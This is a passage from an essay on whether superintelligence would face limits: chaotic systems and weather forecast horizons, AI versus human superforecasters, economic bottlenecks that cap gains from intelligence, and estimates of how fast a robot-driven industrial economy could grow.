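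Reed's argument needs a test in the real economy. A company could let each new model run a small restaurant for a year, without training it on the earlier restaurants' records. The first month's profit would show what the model could do from general knowledge, and the change over the year would show how much it learned on the job. Reed should expect every model to do poorly in the first month. If first-month profits rose steadily from one model to the next, that would count against him, especially if later models had little left to learn during the year.

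Drug companies are already running a slower version of this experiment. IntuitionLabs cites a 2026 count of 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials, of which only eight had completed Phase II. The results that matter most are those for drugs like rentosertib, whose target AI chose from existing data. About 50 completed Phase II trials of such drugs would distinguish a success rate of 60% from the usual 40%.

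## Chaos and forecasting: how far ahead events can be predicted

Unlike a drug company, a forecaster can't wait for slow data to arrive. Chaotic systems, in which tiny measurement errors eventually ruin a forecast, provide the clearest mathematical case for a limit on prediction, and weather is the best-studied example. It is much less clear whether elections and wars have a similar limit, but forecasting tournaments have started to produce evidence.

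### How errors grow

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster's error about the present is ε, then after a time *t* it has grown to roughly

error = ε · e^(λ*t*)

where λ is the growth rate. The error doubles every 0.69/λ. Suppose the forecast stops being useful once the error reaches some size Δ. Solving for *t* gives the *forecast horizon*, the time until that happens:

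horizon = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/ε)

The forecast range grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so huge gains in precision add little time. If errors double every two days, measuring the present ten times as precisely adds about 6.6 days, since an error needs about 3.3 doublings to grow tenfold. Measuring it a million times as precisely adds only about 40 days.

AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round bumper. An error the size of an atom grows to the size of a bumper after 12 bounces. Starting with an error a thousand times smaller would let a player predict only about four more bounces.

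A more intelligent forecaster could still estimate the present state more accurately from the same measurements, which lowers ε, and use a better model, which adds fewer errors. But λ is a property of the system, so better forecasting doesn't change it.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather may be even less predictable than the formula implies, because small features change faster than large ones. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from weather systems 1,000 km across to the whole map, 2.5 days to spread from 500 km to 1,000 km, and half as long each time the starting size is halved. The total is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on, which never reaches ten days however small the first error is. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz described this kind of limit in 1969. Many scientists use the name "butterfly effect" only for this kind of limit, because in ordinary chaos better measurement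 can always extend the horizon, though slowly.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. In the early computer model Charney's group used, errors doubled every five days. Later estimates are only a little higher. According to a 2019 estimate, cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In simulations fine enough to include thunderstorms, the limit was about 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics.

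These figures apply to broad pressure patterns several kilometres up. According to *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024), smaller-scale rainfall is predictable for only one or two days. *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (2018) describes how weather centres went from issuing a single best guess to running many forecasts from slightly different starting points and reporting how likely each outcome is.

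### What AI weather models reach

Meteorologists often call a forecast useful while its *anomaly correlation* stays above 0.6. This number measures how well the predicted map matches the real one after subtracting the seasonal average from both, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. By this standard, forecasts from an AI model trained in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) were useful for 9.1 days, and those from Huawei's Pangu-Weather for 9.3. AI models now outperform the best physics-based ones on many measures while using a tiny fraction of the computing power, but the useful forecasts from these two still fall well short of two weeks.

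Neural networks can forecast the weather, which is a reason to be wary of arguments that something is impossible. Lorenz and others doubted that anyone could forecast weather well just by learning from past weather, and one estimate was that it would take 10³⁰ years of records. Current models learn from about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today, whereas a neural network learns general rules about how weather develops.

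These models don't reproduce the butterfly effect. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent ones and found that they poorly reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think this is part of why the models forecast so well. The training data leave out small, fast features, so the models learn the average effect of those features on large weather systems without the errors those features would introduce.

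To test the idea, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained AI models on a simple simulated system with slow and fast parts. The models trained on all the data behaved more like the real system, but they forecast its slow part about seven times worse than models trained only on the slow part at long intervals. Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern, as the forecasts from its hourly version were useful for only 2.0 days. The hourly version feeds its output back into itself 24 times as often as the daily one, so accumulated errors may explain some of the drop.

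### Could the limit lie beyond 30 days?

Vonich and Hakim asked whether *any* starting state would have led to a good long forecast. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they made a forecast with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They then compared the forecast with the actual weather and calculated how to alter the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, gradually lengthening the forecast.

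The altered starting states cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, which Vonich and Hakim tuned over 32 days, the anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, about three times as long as for the ordinary AI forecasts, and some skill remained until day 33.

Vonich and Hakim needed the later weather to find the starting states, so their method can't yet forecast next month. They argue that the result is still evidence about the atmosphere, because no starting state should have worked for a month if small errors always ruined large-scale forecasts within two weeks. The alterations were also about the same size as ordinary errors in estimates of the current weather, and each starting state had only about 1.6% as many numbers as the weather it had to reproduce, which makes a lucky fit less plausible.

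Alternatively, the altered starting states may have partly compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave them to Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the altered information, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, and the forecasts improved by a similar amount. A better fit therefore doesn't show whether the error it removed came from the starting state or the model.

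They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it helped both models. The gap between the two models' improvements shrank from 64% to 10%, so at least some of the changes probably correct mistakes about the real atmosphere. The two-week limit looks less secure than it did in 2024. But to forecast a month ahead, a superintelligence would have to find such a starting state before the weather happened, and nobody knows whether existing satellites and weather stations collect enough information for that.

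### Predicting a system and steering it

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) generalise from cases like the weather. Writing for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, they point out that people may perform a task nearly as well as possible for two reasons. The task may be so easy that people do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that nobody could do it well. Chaos can be used to prove that a task is of the hard kind, because some uncertainty always remains, if only from quantum effects, and a chaotic system eventually magnifies it until the forecast is useless.

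Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when the details are not. Forecasters can estimate from past records how often it will rain in Paris next July, but not whether it will rain on a given day. In other chaotic systems, the statistics also change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable too, which would make people harder to manipulate. The evidence for this is thin. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but they say it is unclear how much this affects a person's decisions.

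The main reply is von Neumann's point that an agent can often control what it cannot predict. Good pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that return it to them, so the ball spends little time among the bumpers. Commenters on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* note that experts can keep a game going until they are exhausted, even though nobody can predict 12 bounces. One commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* expects a capable AI to choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

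Feedback also makes long forecasts unnecessary. Suppose a magnet could put the pinball back on course after every bounce, to within a tenth of a millimetre. The error would grow to half a millimetre by the next bounce, when the magnet would correct it again, so the controller would never need to predict more than one bounce ahead. Fusion reactors already use fast controllers to hold plasmas that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. A commenter in the pinball discussion concludes that faster control, better prediction and stronger intervention can substitute for one another.

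This reply is convincing for a pinball table or a reactor, where the controller has sensors and magnets in the right places, but it is weaker for the atmosphere. In principle, a disturbance as small as a butterfly's wingbeat could prevent a hurricane, but choosing the right disturbance would require the same precise forecast. Larger and more frequent pushes need less foresight but more equipment. Often the cheapest option is to leave the storm alone and avoid building houses on the coast.

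*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* makes a different objection, which is that if chaotic systems made planning hopeless, humans couldn't plan either. The payoff of greater intelligence depends on how many useful regularities people have yet to find, and we can't work that out from the mathematics of chaos.

### Scoring forecasts of human affairs

Forecasting tournaments are one place to look for undiscovered regularities. They also test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, particularly people who work in teams and use simple software.

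The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the score averages out to

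(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The second term is the irreducible error. For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster still averages 0.21. A forecaster who says 80% averages 0.22, so correcting a ten-point misjudgement improves the score by only 0.01. Good forecasters' scores therefore normally differ only slightly, and detecting the differences takes many questions.

The "true chance" of an event depends on what information a forecaster has. For someone watching a coin toss, heads has a 50% chance, but a robot with a high-speed camera might be able to predict how the coin will land. Similarly, a tournament in which everyone reads the same news can only show the limit of accuracy for forecasters with that information.

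### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and the rest are generated automatically from data such as share prices. In July 2026, Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI would match the best professionals in about six months. The institute replied with its own results in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

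Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were by then statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the answers of several models. It was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The *p*-value for its comparison with the superforecasters was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise 41% of the time. The comparison therefore gives no evidence of a difference in accuracy, though it doesn't prove that the two are equal.

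Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes three main points:

- The human forecasts date from July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions. The institute has to bridge the gap with statistics, which it admits become less reliable over time.
- The superforecasters mostly worked alone and hardly updated their forecasts. In earlier randomised trials, teams did consistently better than individuals.
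- AI systems may be copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

Good Judgment has an obvious commercial interest, but the point about teams matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was largely about teams. The company also reports that the Financial Times tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions, and that the system did about as well as the market, whose prices it relied on heavily.

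Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the copying problem using the benchmark's own data. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were clearly worse than the market price, and none was clearly better after a correction for the number of comparisons. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which 100 is perfect and always saying 50% earns 50:

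| Forecaster, market questions only | Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The institute's own simple AI setups, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same setups, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, with the price | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The simple setups did little better than always guessing 50% when they weren't given the market price, and when they were, their forecasts were less accurate than the price itself. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by a group called Vaticinus Research, similarly found that the amount models add to a market price had not increased over two years, even as the models got larger. So a few elaborate systems have reached parity, but AI models in general have not.

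Even the comparison at the top of the table rests on little data. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, and Cassi's system answered different questions. On those 57, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market 0.100. The superforecasters had seen the market prices and improved on them.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of old human forecasts in its FutureEval series. A team of its professional forecasters answers the same new questions as a team of the ten best bots, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. The scores are logarithmic, so on a yes-or-no question, a one-point lead means the leader gave the actual outcome about 1% more probability, such as 60.6% instead of 60%.

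| Season | Bots' score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

*FutureEval Spring Results* gives the intervals up to spring. The summer score comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and its interval is estimated from the reported *p*-value of 0.935. The professionals have led in every season, but their lead in 2026 is far too small to distinguish from luck. The summer result is also consistent with a real five-point advantage for either side.

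People did slightly better in the individual rankings. In the summer, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so the close result again depends on the best bots.

A bot's forecasting performance depends heavily on how people build it. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own simple bots, running a 2025 model, came 33rd among the 54 people who answered most of the questions in its spring 2026 cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that specialised bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first, as of August. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with a company that makes forecasting AI, had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best people, but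 he now thinks it is close. He says an AI system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

### Why a tie fits both views

As of December 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction hasn't been disproved. AI now matches skilled forecasters but doesn't clearly outperform them. The headline results combine questions about geopolitics with others about business, sport and the weather, so they test the prediction only indirectly.

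We should expect people and machines to tie if both have reached the limit of what can be predicted, but equally if machines are improving and are just now passing human level. People and machines would tie at predicting coin tosses, for example, and more intelligence would never break that tie. In chess, the tie was temporary. Vladimir Kramnik and Garry Kasparov played three matches between them against leading programs in 2002 and 2003, and all three were drawn. In 2006 a program beat Kramnik 4–2, and programs have kept improving since.

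Scores alone don't show how much of the remaining error is irreducible. Suppose the best people and the best AI both average a Brier score of 0.10. If 0.095 of that is irreducible, a superintelligence could lower the score by at most 5%, but if only 0.05 is irreducible, it could halve the score.

The evidence leans towards some room for improvement in forecasting, but it could easily be only a few per cent. Teams of people beat individuals, so individuals are not at the limit. The superforecasters' Brier score was 17% lower than the market's, although on only 57 questions. De Neufville adds that AI forecasters still make mistakes that should be fairly easy to fix, such as failing to read some web pages, and it would be a strange coincidence if they had reached the limit while still making them. However, the change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to show that the bots were still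 improving.

### What would break the tie

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The round will be most informative if the superforecasters work in teams, update their forecasts and use ordinary software, since that is the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. People and machines should answer the same new geopolitical questions on the same day, and some of the questions should have no market price to copy.

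A convincing answer also needs more forecasting questions. The spring FutureEval comparison used 99 and had a margin of error of about 3.6 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so cutting it to 1.2 points would take about 900.

The questions should also range further ahead, because most tournament questions resolve within months. In earlier research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, experts' accuracy fell towards chance at around five years. If AI forecasts two years ahead became as accurate as the best human forecasts one year ahead, AI would have extended the forecasting horizon, even if the two were still equally accurate one month ahead.

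Organisers would then have to repeat the test with each new generation of AI. If AI scores pass those of the best human teams and the lead keeps growing, Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about geopolitics. If the scores flatten near the human level while the same models keep improving at mathematics and programming, the ceiling is probably close, at least for anyone working from public information. Giving some systems private data, such as shipping records or unpublished polls, would show whether better information could raise the ceiling.

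## Output when thinking is cheap and machines are scarce

Good forecasts and plans raise output only if there are machines, materials and people to carry them out. A standard economic formula describes what happens when one input becomes very cheap while another stays scarce. It implies that output can reach a cap however much intelligence AI adds, but the height of the cap depends on two numbers that nobody has measured well.

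### Where the cap comes from

Let *P* stand for physical input, such as machines, buildings and manual work, and *I* for intelligence, whether it comes from people or AI. Output *Y* is then

*Y* = [*a* · *P*ʳ + (1 − *a*) · *I*ʳ]^(1/*r*)

The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much physical input matters, and *r* sets how easily one input can replace the other. If *r* is below zero, *I*ʳ shrinks towards zero as intelligence (*I*) grows, and output approaches a ceiling of *a*^(1/*r*) · *P*.

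With *r* = −1, this is Amdahl's law, and *a* is the part of the work that thinking can't speed up. If *P* and *I* both start at 1, so that output is also 1, the cap is 2 when *a* = 0.5 and 10 when *a* = 0.1. The table shows how the cap, as a multiple of starting output, changes with *r* as well:

| Weight of physical input, *a* | *r* = −1 | *r* = −0.67 | *r* = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.8 | about 1,000 |
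| 0.2 | 5 | 11 | about 10 million |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 | 10 billion |

The cap hardly matters in the last column. With *a* = 0.2, a millionfold increase in intelligence would raise output about 9,300-fold, less than a thousandth of the cap. With *r* = −0.67, the same increase would take output almost exactly to its cap of 11.

Economists usually express *r* as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *r*), which is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.91 in the three columns. All three values are unremarkable, so a modest error in measuring substitution could be the difference between a fivefold gain and a practically unlimited one. If *r* is zero or above, the gain has no cap.

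### Intelligence saturation

Kording, a neuroscientist, and Marinescu, a labour economist, use this formula in *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work* (2025) to explain why AI researchers and economists expect such different things from AI. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording gives the example of a baseball player with an infinitely smart brain, who would still miss some balls because an arm can only move so fast.

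The model's physical sector includes any work that someone has to do in person, even work that takes a lot of thought, such as surgery or arguing a case in court. All work that people could do remotely belongs to the intelligence sector. This is probably a large part of the economy, since about 60% of workers could work from home at the height of the pandemic.

Kording and Marinescu set *r* at −0.67 and *a* at 0.20, which gives the cap of 11. Neither number comes from measuring AI. They chose the weight *a* for illustration, because it produces an interesting path for wages. But we can guess at *a*, because it equals the physical sector's share of income when both inputs start at 1. By their count, manual occupations receive about 30% of American earnings. Buildings and machines also generate income, so the physical share could well be around half, which would lower the cap to 2.8.

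The value of *r* comes from studies of how easily American manufacturers substitute capital for labour. Kording and Marinescu borrowed it, reasoning that capital is more like a physical input and labour more like intelligence. This is a weak point in the argument, because factory workers supply manual work as well as judgement. If the manual work is most of what manufacturers find hard to replace, the estimate has little bearing on AI.

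They also offer indirect evidence that the returns to intelligence diminish. A study of children with IQs above 140 found that they did reasonably well in life but were not all great successes, and it had rejected two future Nobel laureates for scoring too low. A Danish study found that chatbots saved users only about 3% of their working time. But the differences between clever children are tiny compared with the range of intelligence the model covers, and the Danish figure comes from an early generation of chatbots, so we can't tell from either result whether *r* is −1 or −0.1.

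### What happens to wages

In their main simulation, Kording and Marinescu hold the amounts of AI and physical capital constant while AI takes over a growing share of intelligence tasks. More intelligence raises wages by making physical work more productive, but people who lose office jobs compete for physical ones, which lowers wages. With the baseline values, wages rise at first and then fall as automation nears completion.

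| Change to the baseline | Wages as automation proceeds |
|---|---|
| None | Rise, then fall |
| Substitution harder (*r* = −1) | End higher than they started |
| Substitution easier (*r* = −0.1) | End much lower than they started |
| Physical weight of 0.35 | Rise throughout |
| Twice as much physical capital | Reach a higher peak |

Output can therefore grow more when people readily accept substitutes, but workers are worse off. If people happily accept a video lesson in place of a teacher, AI can expand output enormously, but it also takes away the jobs that displaced workers would have moved into.

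The fall in wages depends on holding the amount of AI constant. In another simulation, AI capital doubles every six months while automation takes five years. Wages rise quickly and then level off, because the physical sector limits the gains from more AI. If *r* is 0.25 and AI doubles every two years, wages fall before full automation and grow without limit after it.

In this model, automation can lower wages only if the share of workers in intelligence jobs falls. Statistical agencies could start tracking that share now as an early warning.

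### Bottleneck tasks

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has long studied why growth stays so steady when technology keeps transforming parts of the economy. In a 2019 book chapter, he, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones built on William Baumol's observation that when machines make something cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, so overall growth depends increasingly on whatever is essential and hard to improve. Farm productivity, for example, has risen enormously, and farms now account for only about 1% of American output, so making food even cheaper would hardly affect total output.

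Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the same reasoning to research. He treats a research project as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and combines them with a formula like the one above. About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. Suppose machines became infinitely good at all the tasks this third pays for, and that *r* = −1. Removing a third of the job would make research 1.5 times as fast. The money that used to pay for those tasks could then buy 1.5 times as much work on the other two-thirds. Together, the two effects would make research 2.25 times as fast, which is the most that better machines could achieve without taking over new tasks.

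Taking over new tasks makes far more difference:

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25x |
| 25% | 4x |
| 50% | 9x |
| 90% | 225x |

For a tenfold speed-up, AI has to take over slightly more than half of what human researchers do, however intelligent it is. Benjamin Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them.

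The figure of 225 is too high because it assumes that microscopes, particle accelerators and laboratory buildings also become infinitely productive. If half of the non-labour spending goes on equipment that AI can't improve, then by the same formula automating 90% of the human tasks would make research about 18 times faster. The speedup is smaller because equipment becomes the main constraint once AI does most of the thinking.

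The evidence for *r* is better here than in the model of the whole economy. An earlier study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones estimated *r* separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and found it was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the typical field. But the study looked at how a team's results depend on the people in it, and AI may not combine with people the way people combine with each other. Jones also points out that inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not progressed millions of times faster.

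He expected AI's effects to vary greatly by field, with potentially enormous acceleration in pure mathematics, where nearly every task is cognitive, and perhaps only modest acceleration in drug development. The mathematical results of 2026 fit his prediction for mathematics well.

Jones also warns of a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back each field of research and slow fields hold back the economy. Even so, a small acceleration matters if it lasts. He calculates that raising annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% would make people about 50 times richer in 150 years.

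### When machines build machines

Kording and Marinescu treat *P* as fixed, or nearly so, because capital grows much more slowly than the price of AI falls. The price of a given AI task halves about every six months, while the capital that American businesses use has grown by 3.4% a year since 1987, doubling about every 21 years. But capital grew this slowly in an economy limited by its supply of workers. A commenter on Kording's post objected, like Cotra, that a lack of intelligence may be the main thing holding robots back. If so, better AI would increase *P* as well as *I*, and the cap would rise.

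Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages in which this could happen. First, AI directs human workers through phones and cameras. Then robots replace the workers and build more robots. Finally, molecular-scale machines build almost anything.

Forethought estimates that the first stage alone could raise physical output about tenfold. Directing workers better would double it, running firms better would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again. Multiplying these factors probably overstates the gain. The most productive firms owe part of their lead to better equipment, which AI advice can't supply, and, as the production function describes, twice as many workers can't make twice as much on the same machines.

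For the second stage, the important number is how long robots and factories would take to double. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years. Forethought estimates in two ways how fast it could double if AI could do all the thinking:

- American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all of that value went into new capital, the capital would double in about two years. Better management by AI might bring this down to a year or less.
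- A humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six ordinary labourers on $40,000 a year would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories in a hurry would push this up to between one and two years, and savings on human thinking would bring it down again to about one.

Both calculations are rough, and Forethought's own conclusion varies between about a year and "a few years".

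Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, does the calculation in much more detail in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder starts from official tables of what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017, then uses John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such a system can grow if it reinvests everything. Binder finds that if robots did all the work and there were no other new technology, output could double about every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If half the output went to consumers, it would double every 20 months.

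This is so much faster than today because people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and investing more would be pointless without workers to staff the extra factories. Binder's economy makes its own workers, and a $30,000 robot that replaces $30 an hour of labour around the clock pays for itself in six weeks.

The start would be slower, because today's economy has few suitable robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. In Binder's simulations, electricity generation takes about four years to double, then two more to double again. Robot production grows from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. This is slower than Cotra's forecast of radical technology within a year or two.

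Growth could also speed up as factories gain experience. Forethought looked at how costs have fallen in other industries and concluded that the cost of making a robot would halve after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Each halving would double the growth rate. Suppose each halving takes three doublings, and the first three doublings take a year each. The next three would take six months each, the three after that three months each, and so on. The total would never exceed six years, however many doublings there were. This acceleration can't continue forever, and Forethought uses biology to estimate where it might stop. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so it thinks robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

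### A power system that copies itself in weeks

The comparison with fruit flies shows that physics permits fast replication, but flies can't do industrial work. Binder has tried to find out what physics permits for electricity supply, which an economy would need.

A solar panel can't multiply faster than it generates the energy used to make it. If making a panel takes 100 megajoules and it produces 10 a day, its energy payback time is ten days. According to *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* (Binder, 2026), today's large solar installations take about a year, mostly because manufacturers build them to last 25 years. An economy that doubles every few months doesn't need panels that last that long, so Binder designs everything for one year of service and makes each layer as thin as its function allows.

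The resulting solar panel is a film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, similar to the plastic sheeting that farmers spread over soil. It contains two thin layers of perovskite. Robots would unroll it on the ground and fasten it with steel staples. Batteries made mostly of iron ore would store power for the night, and aluminium lines would carry it up to 1,000 km. The whole system would generate as much energy as was used to build it in about ten days.

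Factories also take energy to build, and a fast-growing economy has little time to spread that energy over their output. Binder gives the example of an aluminium smelting cell, which takes 2.6 terajoules to build. The aluminium it makes in a year embodies about 62 terajoules, so the cell has to run for roughly 16 days before its output embodies as much energy as the cell itself. After including the energy needed to build equipment for 36 processes, along with construction delays, he finds that the power system could double every 16 days at best. The doubling times for his other designs range from 9 to 23 days.

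These figures are limits for the power system alone. In Binder's model, the present economy would double its output in about seven months if it grew as fast as it could. Even if energy were free, doubling would take five and a half months, because steel and machine tools would then limit growth. He thinks mining and smelting would probably keep up with faster growth. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, which have long supply chains and are much harder to analyse from first principles.

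### Mines, assembly, permits and untested designs

Scarce elements are an obvious obstacle to growth this fast. By Binder's figures, known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts of his solar film, and tin would run short near 1,000. The world uses about 18 terawatts, and at 16 days per doubling, the system would grow from that to 100 in 40 days. Binder says that factories could extract iodine from seawater and that a design without caesium should be possible.

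He also points out that mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would barely slow the economy. This doesn't address how long it takes to expand mining. His calculation uses fixed proportions of each input, so an economy that doubles every year must double its mines every year too. A new mine often takes more than a decade to go from discovery to production. Much of that time goes to exploration, finance and permits, which AI might speed up, but miners would still need time to dig the shaft.

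A shortage of skilled assembly workers could similarly limit production. Binder argues that if robots couldn't do one task in 20, the people freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This assumes that a former accountant, for example, can quickly learn the remaining task. If that task is aligning the optics in a chipmaking machine, the number of people who can do it may hardly grow for years.

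Binder expects competition to defeat most permit restrictions, because a state that banned automated factories would lose them to its neighbors and a country that banned them would fall behind its rivals. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview with Binder, describes roughly annual doubling as possible even under heavy regulation. The competition argument works well for factories, which can be built almost anywhere, but less well for copper deposits and for power lines that have to cross other people's land.

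The design also might not work. The best large perovskite module converts 19.3% of sunlight, while Binder's film would have to convert about 25% and survive outdoors for a year with almost no protection. Researchers have run the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours, and it would have to last for thousands. Testing a one-year panel for its full life takes a year, and a system that doubles every 16 days would double about 23 times in that year. Builders would therefore have to cover the land with film before anyone knew how long it lasted. A film that failed after three months would still have produced enough to replace itself several times over, which reduces the risk.

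The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows that such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair. Binder's yearly doubling is the better supported of his two results because it follows from ordinary production data once robots can do the work. The doubling in weeks requires a series of new technologies to all work at once.

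### How hard is each technology to develop?

Epoch AI knows of only one person, Binder, who has publicly done this kind of analysis for a specific technology. Many people have estimated how capable AI could become, and some have estimated its effect on total output. But total output is a poor guide to what people most want to know, such as whether an economy a hundred times larger could build molecular machines or copy a human brain.

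Epoch AI proposes that researchers choose one technology and define it precisely. They would then state the number of AI workers, how fast those workers think and what equipment they control, and estimate how long they would take to develop the technology. Epoch AI also regards the growth rates of fruit flies as weak evidence, since the answer depends on which organism one picks.

This kind of forecasting has worked before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples and that a list of failures might look much worse. It also argues that forecasters don't need to model a superintelligence, which some people say is impossible, because if a billion AI systems with the skills of human experts could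 build something in three years, smarter ones could do it at least as fast.

Even Binder's study leaves out the last part of this procedure. He allows for decades of engineering advances and asks how fast the finished system could multiply, but he doesn't estimate how long AI would need to make those advances or how many trial panels would have to fail first. Tsiolkovsky's calculation was also right, but it didn't show that the rocket would take four decades.

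### AI research as a special case

AI research needs less *P* than most activities do. Its products are largely software, which anyone can copy in seconds, and improvements in AI add to the supply of AI researchers. Its main physical input is computer chips.

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how much room AI has left to progress, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective computing power.

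| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude left |
|---|---|
| Software | about 13 |
| Chip technology | about 6 |
| Number of chips, with solar power on Earth | about 5 |
| Number of chips, with all the Sun's energy | about 9 more |

The figure for chip technology is based on known physics. Landauer's principle allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule, and a simple calculation needs about ten, so chips could do about 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule. Today's chips do about 10¹³. Designs that avoid erasing information might exceed that limit.

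The software figure is much less certain. A human brain does about 10²⁴ calculations in a lifetime of learning. Before GPT-6 existed, Davidson and colleagues guessed that training it would take 10²⁹, which would make it 100,000 times, or five orders of magnitude, less efficient than a person. They added another four to twelve orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution produces inefficient designs. This gave a total of 9 to 17, and they took the midpoint. If even the low end is right, better software alone could multiply effective computing power a billionfold, so the ceiling is unlikely to limit AI in the next few years.

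Whether AI research would run away towards this ceiling depends on a race between two effects. Charles Jones described both in a 1995 growth model, which Ord explains. If *A* is the efficiency of the technology and *L* the amount of research labour, then

rate of progress = δ · *L*^λ · *A*^(1−β)

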